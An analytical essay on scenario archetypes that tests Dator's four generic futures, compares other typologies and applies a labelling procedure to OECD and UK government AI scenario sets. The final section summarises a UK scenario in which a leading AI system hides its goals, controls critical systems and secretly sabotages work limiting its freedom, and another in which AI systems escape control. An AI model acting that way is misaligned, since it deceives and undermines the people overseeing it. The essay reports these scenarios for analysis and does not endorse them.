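Every scenario in the study's 78 sets fit one of the four classes, but this does not show that four classes are enough, because the study only included sets whose scenarios all fit. A scenario that described a fifth kind of future should have received a low rating, which would have excluded its whole set. Some of the 78 sets were also easy to fit because their writers had used archetypes to create them, although Hines and colleagues say these were only a small number.

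The ratings may have been generous, too. In one of the Dow scenarios, "Hydrocarbons Rule", new oil comes from the Caspian, Western chemical firms lose their markets, and production moves to the Middle East, Russia and Central Asia. The team rated it a high fit with new equilibrium. But nobody in the published summary compromises to save the existing industry, and collapse would describe what happens to the Western firms at least as well. If analysts can apply a class this loosely, a high rating is weak evidence that the class describes the scenario well.

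The study also does not show how often scenario sets leave out a class, because Hines and colleagues do not report how many of the 78 sets had a gap. They kept sets in which a class was missing, partly because they sometimes combined two classes in one scenario. The Dow set, for instance, has no separate collapse because they labelled its opening scenario "Baseline/Collapse". Streit and colleagues give two examples from elsewhere: a Millennium Project set on work in 2050 with no new equilibrium, and an OECD set on jobs with no collapse.

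The best place to look for a missing class would be in the more than twenty sets that the team rejected, but the article does not describe the scenarios that failed to fit.

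## Other typologies, and whether four classes are enough

The study by Hines and colleagues cannot settle whether four classes are enough. The usual case for four rests on Dator's collection of images instead. It has four steps:

1. Researchers in Hawaii collected images of the future from many sources and cultures.
2. The images fell into four classes.
3. The images that people hold cover the main kinds of future that could happen.
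4. A scenario set with an example of each class therefore leaves out no major kind of future.

The first step is sound as far as it goes, though without a list of the images nobody can check what the collection missed.

The second step has a strong and a weak version. In the 2013 address, Dator argued the strong one, that all images of the future fit the four classes, and Felknor and colleagues repeat it for images from across the world. *Four Generic Futures*, a guide to the method from the arts and research network FoAM, credits Dator only with the weak one, that most images are likely to fit. Dator's 2009 paper supports the weak version, since it names two kinds of image that fit none of the four classes. If only most images fit, a set of scenarios can contain all four classes and still omit a future that somebody has imagined.

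Fergnani and Song (2020), in *Discovering Six Novel Scenario Archetypes in Science Fiction Films*, write that Dator's method is widely used but has "never been rigorously tested". In their view, a test would check whether the four classes "parsimoniously explain the variation of human imagination". Parsimony matters because anyone can sort a set of documents into four classes, or even two, if the classes are broad enough. A proper test would compare four classes with three or six and count the documents that each set of classes fails to cover.

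Few writers state the third step, but the argument fails without it, and a collection of images cannot support it.

Even if the first three steps held, the fourth would be too strong, because the classes are so broad. Dator's collapse class ranges from a long depression to human extinction. A set of scenarios whose only collapse is a depression would therefore cover the class without prompting readers to consider extinction.

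Other researchers have sorted the future from different starting points. If they arrived at the same classes independently, the second step would look stronger.

### The Global Scenario Group

The Stockholm Environment Institute convened the Global Scenario Group (GSG) in 1995 to study what a sustainable world would require. Gallopin, Hammond and colleagues (1997), in *Branch Points*, set out its typology, which does not come from a collection of images. It turns on whether the basic structure of industrial society continues and, if it doesn't, whether the change is for the better. Conventional Worlds are futures of continuity, Barbarization is fundamental change for the worse, and Great Transitions are fundamental change for the better. Each has two variants, which can be compared with Dator's classes:

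| GSG variant | What happens | Closest of Dator's classes | Strongest alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market Forces (Conventional Worlds) | Governments leave social and environmental problems to competitive markets | Continued growth: world output rises more than elevenfold in a century | None is close |
| Policy Reform (Conventional Worlds) | Governments act together against poverty and environmental damage | Continued growth: the economy and consumer habits carry on | Discipline: governments constrain the economy for fairness and survival |
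| Breakdown (Barbarization) | Conflict spirals and institutions disintegrate | Collapse: output and population fall | None is close |
| Fortress World (Barbarization) | Elites in protected enclaves control an impoverished majority | Collapse: most people lose income and basic rights | Continued growth: world income still rises slowly |
| Eco-communalism (Great Transitions) | Self-reliant local communities govern themselves face to face | Discipline: people choose small technology and local economies | Collapse: it may be the only way to get there |
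| New Sustainability Paradigm (Great Transitions) | A connected world adopts new values and consumes less | Discipline: people limit consumption for equality and nature | Transformation of the "high spirit" kind: the values are new |

All six variants fit somewhere among Dator's four classes, but Dator's transformation has no real counterpart among the six, because none of them depends on technology remaking human beings. Gallopin and colleagues mention "miracle" technologies only as one of several "sideswipes", major surprises such as a world war or a pandemic that could strongly influence any future. An analyst who checked a set of AI scenarios against the GSG typology would therefore not notice that the set lacked a posthuman future.

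Fortress World's main feature is the wall between the few and the many. This shows a weakness in Dator's classes, which have little to do with how resources are distributed. Dator counted the space future as continued growth despite its gigantic underclass. Fortress World fits collapse only slightly better than continued growth, because the many get somewhat poorer.

The GSG's three main classes look logically complete, since a structure either continues or changes and a change is either good or bad, but this depends on people agreeing which changes are good. Some readers would welcome a world of enhanced, half-artificial people, while others would dread it. The descriptions of the classes are also narrower than their definitions. Great Transitions are supposed to include any favourable transformation, but both variants are green and egalitarian, so a high-tech consumer paradise fits neither.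 Gallopin and colleagues acknowledge that their variants are pure cases, and that more nuanced scenarios would include blends, regional variation and sudden jumps.

In *Great Transition*, Raskin, Banuri and colleagues (2002) later added a seventh item, Muddling Through, to the six variants. They traced each variant to a worldview and its intellectual ancestors, with Adam Smith behind Market Forces and Thomas Malthus behind Breakdown. For Muddling Through, they listed the ancestor as "Your brother-in-law (probably)". They call it an "anti-worldview", common among people who would rather not speculate about the global future. It is an attitude, and people who hold it could live in any of the six variants.

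### More than 160 scenarios

The largest attempt to fit other people's scenarios into the GSG typology came from a British research project on urban regeneration. The project needed scenarios to test whether today's measures for sustainable cities would still work in 40 years. In *Scenario Archetypes*, Hunt, Lombardi and colleagues (2012) asked whether they could reuse the GSG's variants instead of writing another set. They found over 450 scenarios published between 1997 and 2011 and placed over 160 of them in the six variants, using the scenarios' narratives and comparisons others had made.

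This shows that the six variants describe many published scenarios reasonably well, but not that they describe all of them. Hunt and colleagues do not say how many scenarios they tried and failed to place, so the remaining 290 or so may or may not include a whole missing class.

The 160 scenarios are also not all independent of one another. One set, on Africa's environment, used the GSG's own narratives, and members of the GSG worked on another, the United Nations' *Global Environment Outlook*. A single British scenario, "World Markets", is listed with references to twelve publications. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge such links but still find it reassuring that so many authors arrived at the same six types.

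Some scenarios fit their assigned archetypes only loosely. "Technogarden", in which open markets and green technology manage the environment, appears under both Policy Reform and Fortress World. Hunt and colleagues put "Powerdown" under Policy Reform, where consumer values are supposed to survive, although its path of "self-limitation, cooperation and sharing" is close to a definition of Dator's discipline.

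Only three scenarios fell under Breakdown. Hunt and colleagues suggest that people avoid it because it is the world they would least like to consider. They also say it is a poor test of a sustainability measure, since conditions may already be too bad for the measure to help. They recommend four of the six variants for British research, leaving out Breakdown and Eco-communalism. A team that follows this advice will have no scenario of general collapse unless it counts Fortress World.

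An earlier classification by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reveals more about what the GSG typology lacks. The IPCC's *Global Futures Scenarios* covers 124 scenarios in four groups. The published counts, which add up to 118, are 20 pessimistic scenarios, 40 that continue current trends, 37 about sustainable development and 21 in a group called High-Tech Optimist. The panel's authors say the groups correspond "quite closely" to the GSG's classes. But when Hunt and colleagues matched the same groups to GSG variants, they left the entry for High-Tech Optimist blank, as they did for a "Technological Age" class that another British team had found.

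Their defence is that technology runs through all the variants and so needs no class of its own. This is reasonable for most of the 21 scenarios, where technology makes the world more prosperous or solves its problems. Those scenarios could probably also fit under Dator's continued growth. The defence is weaker for futures in which technology changes who or what makes up society, because no GSG variant covers those.

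Some scenarios in the IPCC figures resemble the flat future that Dator set aside. The economy stays about the same size as at the time of writing in 13 of the 102 scenarios that describe its size, and technology stays at about the same level in nine of the 98 that describe it. Some of the flat economies may be deliberate, which would put those scenarios in Dator's discipline class, but the published figures don't separate them. Still, people who write about the future in fast-changing societies clearly sometimes imagine that things will stay roughly as they are.

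### Documents and films

Alessandro Fergnani, a futurist in Singapore, worked on two studies that sound like tests of Dator's four classes. In the first, *Extracting scenario archetypes*, Fergnani and Jackson (2019) used software to analyse documents about the future and wrote up the results as scenarios, with the future of work as their example. They started with Dator's classes and looked for material to put into each, although the title suggests that the archetypes came out of the documents. This method saves time, but it could not have discovered a fifth class.

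The second study could have. Fergnani and Song (2020), in *The six scenario archetypes framework*, analysed 140 science fiction films set in the future. They used grounded theory, a procedure in which researchers build their categories from the material instead of fixing them beforehand. Six classes emerged, and Cherryflava's *Science fiction can help us explore the future better*, a blog article, reproduces the definitions. They compare with Dator's as follows:

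| Film class | What happens | Closest of Dator's classes | Strongest alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth & Decay | Corporations take over public functions, and technology advances while living conditions worsen | Continued growth: today's capitalism expands | Collapse: society shows signs of decay |
| Threats & New Hopes | Life is much as it is now until a catastrophe looms and governments unite to stop it | Continued growth, if the rescue works | Collapse, if it fails |
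| Wasteworlds | Catastrophe has left scattered tribes who barter and fight | Collapse: civilisation has fallen back to subsistence | None is close |
| The Powers That Be | After a catastrophe, dictators control technology, ostensibly to prevent another | Discipline: rulers impose limits for the sake of survival | Continued growth: technical progress resumes |
| Disarray | Crime, war, infertility or disease plagues an otherwise familiar world | Collapse: public order has broken down | Continued growth: much of the old economy survives |
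| Inversion | A superior civilisation, agent or organism outpaces or subjugates humanity | Collapse: Dator's causes include invasion | Transformation: humans are no longer the leading intelligence |

Dator's four classes already cover most of what the other typologies contain. Threats & New Hopes is hard to place among them because it describes a danger and leaves the outcome open. A successful rescue fits better in the Houston classes, as a new equilibrium. Only Inversion might be a new class, and it splits between two of Dator's classes.

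The film list has six classes, but it is no more complete than Dator's, because none of the six is a society in which people live well. It omits voluntary discipline and any transformation that people would enjoy. Film-makers need conflict, so they are unlikely to make films about contented societies.

*Beyond archetypes* (Lee, 2021) makes a related criticism. Five of the six classes involve catastrophic change, which Lee connects to the thriller plots that dominate science fiction. Lee also argues that this procedure can't reveal the range of human imagination, and complains that *Her*, *Blade Runner* and *Avatar* all end up in Growth & Decay. The complaint about the films is partly unfair, because an archetype is supposed to ignore most of what makes a story distinctive. But *Her* could have gone into Inversion, since it is about artificial assistants that outgrow their human users and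 leave. Cherryflava's example of Threats & New Hopes is *Transcendence*, in which a scientist's uploaded mind becomes a superhuman machine. Stories about AI can therefore be scattered across other classes even when a list has a class for superior agents.

### Futures that fit badly

Oscillation is the simplest difficulty. Suppose that for a century a country's output repeatedly doubles over twenty years and then halves in a crash. The country is in continued growth at the top of each boom and in collapse at the bottom of each crash, and over the whole century it is roughly flat. A labour ministry with a payroll-funded unemployment scheme needs to know whether the fund can refill between crashes. It couldn't learn that from a set with one growth scenario and one collapse scenario, even though the set would seem to cover both phases. The GSG scenarios do allow one kind of world to turn into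 another. As Hunt and colleagues summarise them, Fortress World may fall into Breakdown, and Eco-communalism may grow out of the recovery. But these are single changes, not a repeating cycle.

A future of **lasting divergence between regions** poses a similar problem, because different regions can fit different scenarios at the same time. *Which Future Are We Living In?* (Raskin, 2022), by one of the GSG's founders, describes the world of 2002 as a "mosaic patchwork" of all six scenarios. Raskin thought the world was still a mixture in 2022, but in different proportions. Gilberto Gallopín, replying in the same forum, saw local patches of almost every variant but not of the New Sustainability Paradigm.

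An analyst who gives such a world a single label will choose the one that fits its largest region and hide the others. Classifying each region separately is more accurate but leaves out the relations between them. If the analyst classifies the enclaves of Fortress World as continued growth and the land outside as collapse, these labels don't show that the people inside keep the others out. The political theorist Diana Coole pointed out in the forum that even Fortress World covers two arrangements. In one, rich nations close their borders to migrants, and in the other, wealthy elites shut themselves off from everyone around them, which could happen in India as well as in Europe.

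The IPCC's pessimistic group includes nine scenarios in which the world breaks into antagonistic blocs. These fit within Dator's four classes, usually under collapse, but a set of scenarios can include a collapse without including a world divided into blocs.

**Muddling through** is a future in which problems are neither solved nor fatal and nobody chooses a direction. It amounts to ordinary continued growth if output rises anyway, and to the flat future if it doesn't. Raskin calls "business-as-usual" an illusion and expects muddling to end in discontinuity. That may be right, but it is a forecast, like Dator's case against the flat future, and so not a reason to leave a class out of a list meant to help people question their forecasts.

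In **a world run by non-human agents**, software might own the companies and make the laws. The economy could grow faster than ever, and people might live in comfort, dwindle or disappear. Such a world could therefore be classed as continued growth, transformation or collapse, and so could an AI takeover. Dator's classes describe what happens to growth, social order and human nature, but not who is in charge. A fifth class for "non-human rule" would overlap with several of the existing ones, so it makes more sense to record who governs separately from each scenario's class.

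The same goes for oscillation and regional divergence, since a scenario can alternate between classes or contain several at once. Of the awkward cases, only the flat future is a plausible fifth class, because it describes a distinct pattern of change and published scenarios contain examples of it.

### Who writes the scenarios

Some of these gaps may depend on who helps design the scenarios. Harmáčková, Eisenack and colleagues (2025), in *Value archetypes in future scenarios*, studied 257 scenarios about people and nature from peer-reviewed publications. They recorded who had helped design each one and which of ten value attributes it contained, such as nature being useful or being valuable in itself. Nature was presented as useful in 97% of the scenarios, but as valuable in itself in only 25%.

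Harmáčková and colleagues then used an algorithm to find the small group of recurring three-attribute combinations that covered the most scenarios. They wanted few enough classes to simplify the set, but enough to show how the scenarios differed. Five combinations covered all but 14 scenarios, of which three had too few attributes to qualify and 11 had very unusual mixtures. Nobody has published a similar count of uncovered scenarios for Dator's four classes. The number five still depends on the decision to use three attributes per class, though the team tried other settings and found them less helpful.

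The team measured how often each class of scenario occurred with each type of designer, relative to chance. Scenarios that value nature for itself and for society involved experts and academics less often than chance would predict, and governments and community groups more often. This is only an association, and the categories are coarse. The same group usually writes several scenarios with different values, so a scenario does not simply reproduce its writers' opinions. But the association suggests that a collection of scenarios by academics would contain fewer of some kinds than a collection by villagers.

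The five value classes did not match the types that biodiversity researchers normally use, such as Economic Optimism and Regional Sustainability. Careful researchers can therefore sort the same scenarios into different groups, depending on which features they compare, so futures probably do not fall naturally into any one set of groups.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

Most of these lists include something like continued growth and something like collapse, so a set that lacks either one looks suspicious. But the lists could agree and still be incomplete, because scenario writers read each other's work, borrow narratives and often use the same two axes. Hunt and colleagues note that practitioners regard four as the most scenarios an audience can easily follow, so four classes may be popular partly because that number suits a workshop.

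Sorting more scenarios would not settle whether four classes are enough. If researchers collected another thousand and every one fit, they would have better evidence about what scenario writers imagine, but the collection would still lack any future that no one has described.

Dator's list probably illustrates the point. Dator has said that the four images have existed throughout history, but the 2009 definition of transformation depends on modern technology. Anyone who sorted images of the future in 1750 would have found plenty of growth, collapse and religious restraint, but little or nothing about machines that take over human thought. They could not have inferred from that whether such machines were possible.

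## How to sort a scenario set into archetypes

Whichever list of classes an analyst uses, somebody has to decide where each scenario belongs. People have sometimes done this loosely: Hunt and colleagues put "Technogarden" under two archetypes at once, and Hines and colleagues rated a doubtful new equilibrium as a high fit. A fixed procedure still requires judgement, but it lets other people see the judgements and dispute them:

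1. Fix the level of analysis and the end date.
2. Write a decision rule for each class before reading the scenarios.
3. Have two people separately give each scenario a main class, a secondary class if it needs one, and a strength of fit.
4. Compare the labels and record the disagreements.
5. List the classes that are empty or only weakly filled.

This is a **coverage check**, since its purpose is to find the classes that a set does not cover.

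### Choosing the level and the end date

The **level of analysis** is the thing whose future the analyst classifies. For AI scenarios, it could be AI capability, the AI industry, a national economy or humanity. A scenario can belong to a different class at each level. Suppose AI models stop improving in 2027, but firms spend the next ten years learning to use the ones they have. AI capability stays flat while the economy grows. If AI developers had borrowed heavily because they expected better models, their industry could collapse in the same scenario.

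The reverse can also happen. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes sceptics who think AI may well match human abilities, but that regulation, a shortage of robots, the cost of reorganising firms and public opposition could delay its economic effects until the 2040s or later. If they are right, a scenario for 2035 could count as transformation for AI capability but continued growth for the economy.

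Virmajoki and Laakkonen (2024), in *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society*, propose writing one set of scenarios about AI and another about the society around it, then "injecting" each AI scenario into each society. They argue for this with a thought experiment about the atomic bomb. Leo Szilard filed a patent on the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in 1938, and the United States tested a bomb in July 1945, at the end of a world war and just before the Cold War. Virmajoki and Laakkonen ask what would have happened if the science had been ready in the early 1930s, during the Great Depression, when extremist movements were growing and Germany and Japan would soon seek new territory. The bomb might have deterred a world war, or countries might have used it early in regional conflicts, and no one could have told which from the physics alone.

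The thought experiment cannot measure how much the surrounding society matters, because nobody can check a history that did not happen. It does show how little can be inferred about a technology's effects from a description of the technology alone. In Virmajoki and Laakkonen's more modest worked example, software that finds connections between research fields speeds up collaboration at universities that want their departments to work together and makes little difference at universities that do not.

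They also apply the idea to Dator's classes. Rapid progress in AI may be growth for the technology and collapse for the labour market, and they conclude that "nothing is a collapse in itself". Two people who have not agreed on a level may therefore label the same scenario differently without noticing that they are answering different questions.

Scenarios about AI alone also tend to leave people's attitudes unchanged. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios in which AI gradually displaces human influence for extending existing trends while taking today's attitudes for granted. Some scenario sets vary society separately from AI. For example, the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* has five scenarios but only three trajectories of AI capability, so some scenarios with different societies share a trajectory.

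The end date matters because a scenario can pass through several classes, as Dator's fourth space future does. The simplest solution is to label each scenario by its condition at the end date and record any earlier class as secondary. If a scenario has no end date, the analyst should choose one and apply it to the whole set.

### Writing the decision rules

A decision rule states the conditions a scenario must meet to belong to a class. In *intercoder agreement with atlas.ti*, a guide to checking how consistently people label texts, Krippendorff says the lead researcher should write the instructions without reference to the texts to be labelled. Otherwise the researcher can adjust a rule until a favourite example fits. People working independently of each other then apply the instructions.

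At the level of a society, the rules could be:

| Class | Use this label if, at the end date | Do not use it merely because |
|---|---|---|
| Continued growth | The economy is larger or recovering, and today's basic institutions still work | AI is improving |
| Collapse | Output, population or public order has fallen to a much lower level, or people have died out | One industry has failed |
| Discipline | People have deliberately given up or limited growth for survival, fair distribution or chosen values | Growth has stopped |
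| Transformation | Technology has changed human life so much that basic arrangements, such as living on wages, no longer apply | The economy is growing very fast |
| Flat | The economy is about the same size as before, and nobody chose to limit it | The scenario does not mention the economy |

The fifth row covers the flat future. The rule for transformation is looser than Dator's 2009 definition. An analyst who uses Dator's definition will find more sets with no transformation, so analysts should report which definition they used.

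The rules also need a "none of these" option. Krippendorff advises researchers to ignore any new categories that people invent while labelling, except as suggestions for improving the instructions. That makes sense for measuring agreement, but a coverage check is also supposed to find gaps in the list of classes, which it can't do if people must force every scenario into an existing class.

For the same reason, analysts should keep and examine any set that contains a low fit, instead of dropping it as Hines and colleagues did.

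### Scenarios that belong to two classes

Suppose a country keeps AI out of its classrooms while the rest of its economy booms. The main class is continued growth, because the limit affects only one part of society, and the secondary class is discipline. Recording only the main class would leave out the scenario's one deliberate limit.

There is a precedent for such mixed labels in a study for astronomers. Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024), in *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, wanted to know what traces of technology a distant civilisation might leave, so they wrote ten scenarios for Earth in a thousand years. The technosphere is the physical infrastructure that people build, including anything they put into space. The team used general morphological analysis to combine two kinds of economy, four of politics and two of social organisation. Three of the 16 combinations survived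 the consistency check, and the team gave each an archetype from Dator's list:

- **Discipline/collapse:** one ruler controls a society with scarce resources. Power becomes more concentrated, and life gets worse for most people.
- **Growth/collapse:** a few rulers compete over scarce resources, much as they do today. The society has both grown and collapsed at some point during the thousand years.
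- **Transformation:** resources are plentiful and everyone shares political power, which would require breakthroughs.

The slash joins two classes that describe the same condition in the first label but different periods in the second. Readers can't tell this from the labels alone, so a mixed label should show whether its classes apply at the same time or one after the other.

The team labelled these three societies before adding technology to them, and the labels do not always suit the finished scenarios. "Big Brother is Watching" uses the discipline/collapse society, yet its energy use is still growing by 0.12% a year after a thousand years. The transformation society is used in "Golden Age", where growth has stopped, and in "Deus Ex Machina", where a civilisation of sentient machines spreads through the solar system and grows by nearly 1% a year. It is also used in "Out of Eden", where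 people on Earth limit their own growth while others expand into space. That scenario fits discipline at the level of Earth, but transformation or continued growth at the level of humanity. Analysts should therefore label each finished scenario rather than its parts.

Haqq-Misra and colleagues also had a short rule for each class. Growth is an upward trajectory, collapse a downward one, discipline a steady one, and transformation a disjointed one. These rules are quick to apply, but the one for discipline ignores whether a society chose to stay steady. A society that tries to grow but can't would count as disciplined. In a set of AI scenarios, a ban on better AI and a failure to build it would fall in the same class.

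The study also excludes human extinction by assumption, so neither of its two collapse labels covers that.

### Measuring agreement between two people

Suppose two people label 20 scenarios from several sets and choose the same main class for 15. Their agreement is 15/20, or 0.75. They would have agreed on some scenarios even if they had assigned the labels at random, and the number depends on how often each person used each class.

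Suppose both used continued growth for eight scenarios, collapse for six, transformation for four and discipline for two. As shares of 20, these are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If both people had assigned their labels at random in these proportions, the chance that they would both choose continued growth for a given scenario is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Doing the same for each class and adding the results gives the agreement expected by chance:

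0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30

Cohen's kappa compares the actual improvement over chance with the largest possible improvement:

kappa = (0.75 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.64

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. A result of 0.64 is respectable but far from conclusive. *Evaluating inter-rater reliability*, a statistical commentary, reports McHugh's objection to calling 0.61 "substantial". McHugh's stricter scale classes values from 0.60 to 0.79 as only moderate agreement.

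 On McHugh's stricter scale, values from 0.60 to 0.79 show only moderate agreement.

Twenty scenarios are also too few to estimate kappa precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.37 to 0.91, or from minimal to almost perfect agreement on McHugh's scale. This uses a common formula for the standard error, which appears in *Modified T2 Statistics for Improved Detection of Aided Cortical Auditory Evoked Potentials*, a study of hearing tests for infants. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025) warn in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* that such intervals can be unreliable with two observers and fewer than 30 cases. Most published sets have only four or five scenarios, so it makes little sense to calculate kappa for a single set.

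Kappa can also be misleading when nearly all the scenarios belong to one class, as they may in a collection of AI scenarios. Suppose each person labels 19 of the 20 scenarios as continued growth and one as collapse, but they choose different scenarios for collapse. They agree on 18 of 20, or 0.90, which looks excellent. But chance alone would give 0.905, so kappa is about −0.05. For the coverage check, the important result is that the two people never agree on a collapse.

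It therefore helps to measure agreement for each class separately. Vanbelle and colleagues describe a measure that divides the number of cases both people put in a class by the average of their two totals for that class. In the example with a kappa of 0.64, each person used discipline twice. They could have used it for four different scenarios, in which case their agreement on discipline would be zero despite the kappa of 0.64.

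One person with an unusual standard can lower agreement substantially. Vanbelle and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which five obstetricians judge whether 20 recordings of unborn babies' heart rates are abnormal. One obstetrician calls 12 abnormal, while the others call between six and nine abnormal. Kappa is 0.45 for all five and 0.75 without that obstetrician. In scenario work, someone might lower agreement by treating any large economic change as transformation. A clearer rule could fix this, but the two people should test it on new scenarios, because they will probably agree more when they relabel the old ones even if the rule doesn't help.

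Even perfect agreement would not show that the labels are right, because the labelers may share a bias. Two colleagues who both regard a ban on AI as absurd, for example, may both label a scenario about such a ban as a collapse. It helps to choose labelers with different backgrounds and to publish both sets of labels, with the reasons for any changes to them.

After the comparison, a class counts as filled if both people chose it as the main class of the same scenario with a high or medium fit. It is weakly filled if it appears only as a secondary class, only with a low fit, or only in one person's labels. It is empty if neither person used it.

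### The OECD's four scenarios

In February 2026, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published a set of AI scenarios, which it describes as a baseline for analysing future developments and their potential impacts. The paper, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), uses information up to October 2025 and describes what the best AI systems might be able to do by 2030. It scores AI from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, such as language, creativity and handling objects, with 5 roughly equal to human performance.

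They also estimate the length of task AI could complete at least half the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. These estimates depend mainly on how quickly that length doubles. In the first scenario, the length levels off at twice the 2025 figure. In the second, each doubling takes 30% longer than the last. In the third, the doubling time stays constant, and in the fourth, each doubling comes 10% faster than the last.

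At the level of AI capability, the classes need slightly different rules. Continued growth means that AI keeps improving, and transformation means that it becomes a different kind of thing, such as a system that can do most of what people can. A flat trajectory that nobody chose is **stagnation**. The four scenarios then look fairly varied:

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Class for AI capability | Strongest alternative |
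|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Completes four-hour software tasks; all nine scores unchanged | Stagnation: existing methods reach their limits | Discipline: policy is one possible cause |
| Progress Slows | Completes two-day software tasks; most scores are 3 | Continued growth: AI improves, but more slowly | Stagnation: some abilities hardly change |
| Progress Continues | Completes 24-day software tasks; most scores are 4 | Continued growth: the recent pace continues | Transformation: AI outclasses experts in many kinds of reasoning |
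| Progress Accelerates | Completes software tasks of over a month; seven scores are 5 | Transformation: AI matches people in most or all cognitive abilities | Continued growth: the same trend, only faster |

How to classify the stall doesn't depend on whether events have overtaken it, but the end date does affect the labels. Some of the experts Hobbs and colleagues consulted expect fairly slow progress until 2030 but still expect AI to reach the abilities in Progress Accelerates in later decades. The future they expect would count as continued growth in a set that ended in 2030 and could count as transformation in one that ended in 2050.

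At the level of society, the scenarios are much harder to sort. None of the four descriptions says what happens to employment, incomes or total output. An analyst can only guess from what AI does, so every label has a low fit:

| Scenario | Class for society | Strongest alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Continued growth: people keep adopting existing AI | Flat: adoption may add little to output |
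| Progress Slows | Continued growth: AI works as a useful assistant | Flat, for the same reason |
| Progress Continues | Continued growth: people still direct AI's work | Transformation: AI can do many month-long professional tasks |
| Progress Accelerates | Transformation: AI can do almost all professional tasks in digital environments | Continued growth: people may still work for wages |

An analyst should check the eight variations that Hobbs and colleagues list, two for each scenario, before calling any class empty. If progress stalls, AI might become a narrow tool or a simple agent. If progress slows, it might gain simple robots or remain "socially limited". If progress continues, it might be forgetful or confined to digital work. If progress accelerates, it might match people at physical tasks too, or become superintelligent.

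Someone who sorted the variations by title could easily find a discipline scenario that isn't there. "Socially-Limited AI" is about AI that copes badly with groups of people and with social cues, though the title suggests that society restricts AI. "Digital-Only AI" is also about a technical weakness, not a rule against robots. The superintelligence variation makes transformation more plausible, but it covers only what the AI can do, not whether people prosper, lose control or die out, so it does not supply a collapse scenario.

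Discipline appears briefly in the explanations of how each future might come about. Hobbs and colleagues list public caution and deliberate policy, along with falling investment, as possible causes of the stall or the slowdown. But the scenarios do not describe a society that has chosen restraint, so discipline is weakly filled at best. Continued growth and transformation are also weakly filled, because their labels rest on guesses about society, and collapse is empty.

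Hobbs and colleagues recognise that AI capability does not determine what society is like. They write that a technical stall could coincide with high investment and broad acceptance of AI, and that rapid progress could coincide with falling acceptance. They also say that their scenarios are not "collectively exhaustive". The gaps are therefore not a serious fault in a set about AI capability. They matter if a government uses only this set to plan for AI's effects, because planners could mistake four speeds of progress for four different societies.

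Virmajoki and Laakkonen's method can help add the missing societies. For example, Progress Continues could be set in a country where a debt crisis has brought down banks and public services while AI developers abroad keep improving their systems, which would add a collapse scenario. Placing the same AI in a country that reserves certain jobs for people, as in the labour ministry example, would add a discipline scenario.

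Combining the four OECD scenarios with a society from each of Dator's four classes gives 16 pairs, some of which make little sense. For instance, Progress Accelerates doesn't fit a world that has agreed to stop developing AI, though it could fit a single country that has stopped while others continue. Analysts who reject a pair should record whether they judged it for the whole world or for one country. Otherwise, they may discard a future that is possible only for a single country.

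## AI scenario sets from governments and institutions

An analyst has to guess about jobs and incomes in the OECD's scenarios. Four other sets, from a government, a think tank, a forum for business leaders and a consulting firm, contain more about both, so most of their scenarios are easier to label at the level of society. Only one person labelled these four sets, so the rule for calling a class filled, weakly filled or empty applies here without requiring two people to agree.

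### Five scenarios for British policymakers

In June 2026, the UK government published *AI Scenarios 2030*, a set of five scenarios that departments can test their policies against. It updates the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), which the office first prepared in a hurry for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023.

The 2023 team chose five critical uncertainties, meaning factors that are hard to predict and matter greatly to the future of AI. They gave each one two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which makes 32 combinations. They then checked every outcome against every other, as the Norwegian defence analysts did, and removed the combinations that were implausible or incoherent. Thirteen remained, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. Such a vote can remove a whole class of future that nobody considers impossible, because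 it had to drop eight coherent combinations regardless of their content.

The 2026 version has six uncertainties, because reviewers' comments led the office to separate how widely people use AI from what it does to their jobs. Each scenario gets a score from 1 to 5 on all six:

- **Capability:** how fast AI improves, and where it matches or beats people.
- **Distribution and model access:** how many companies and countries develop the best AI, and who can use it.
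- **Security:** whether AI stays under control, and how much damage criminals and hostile states can do with it.
- **Adoption:** how widely people use AI, and how much they let it do unsupervised.
- **Labour displacement:** whether AI mostly replaces workers or mostly helps them.
- **Global cooperation:** whether countries agree on rules for AI or fight over it.

The office rewrote all the scenarios, but four of the five have a clear predecessor in the 2023 set.

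| Scenario | Class for society in 2030 | Reason | Strongest alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Continued growth, with discipline second (medium fit) | AI adds a little to growth, and public opposition keeps it out of some sensitive work | Flat: AI's effect on the economy is minimal |
| Open Frontier | Continued growth (medium fit) | Cheap AI that anyone can download raises productivity considerably | Collapse: cyberattacks disrupt critical infrastructure, and some AI systems escape control |
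| Augmented Growth | Continued growth (high fit) | The economy booms, real wages rise and unemployment is stable | Discipline: law and custom keep people involved in most tasks |
| Transformation Economy | Continued growth (low fit) | People who lose office jobs still need and look for paid work | Transformation: AI does most of the work that people could do remotely |
| Take-Off | Transformation (medium fit) | Most people can no longer contribute much through mental work, and they approve AI decisions they barely understand | Continued growth: the economy grows as fast as in the post-war boom |

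Despite its name, Transformation Economy is not classed as transformation here. Unemployment reaches recession levels, only half of the people AI replaces find new work, and most of the profits go abroad. But the office expects many of the others to move into care, hospitality and construction at lower wages, so people still live by selling their labour. The office mentions a possible new social contract only in its outlook to 2040. An analyst who chose 2040 as the end date could reasonably class the scenario as transformation.

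The end date matters even more for Take-Off. The leading AI system has hidden goals, controls critical systems and secretly sabotages work that might limit its freedom, but by 2030 it has not yet done any great damage. The office warns of devastating harm, and in the most extreme case a threat to human existence, but again only in the outlook to 2040, so a department that plans for 2030 will read about a dangerous boom.

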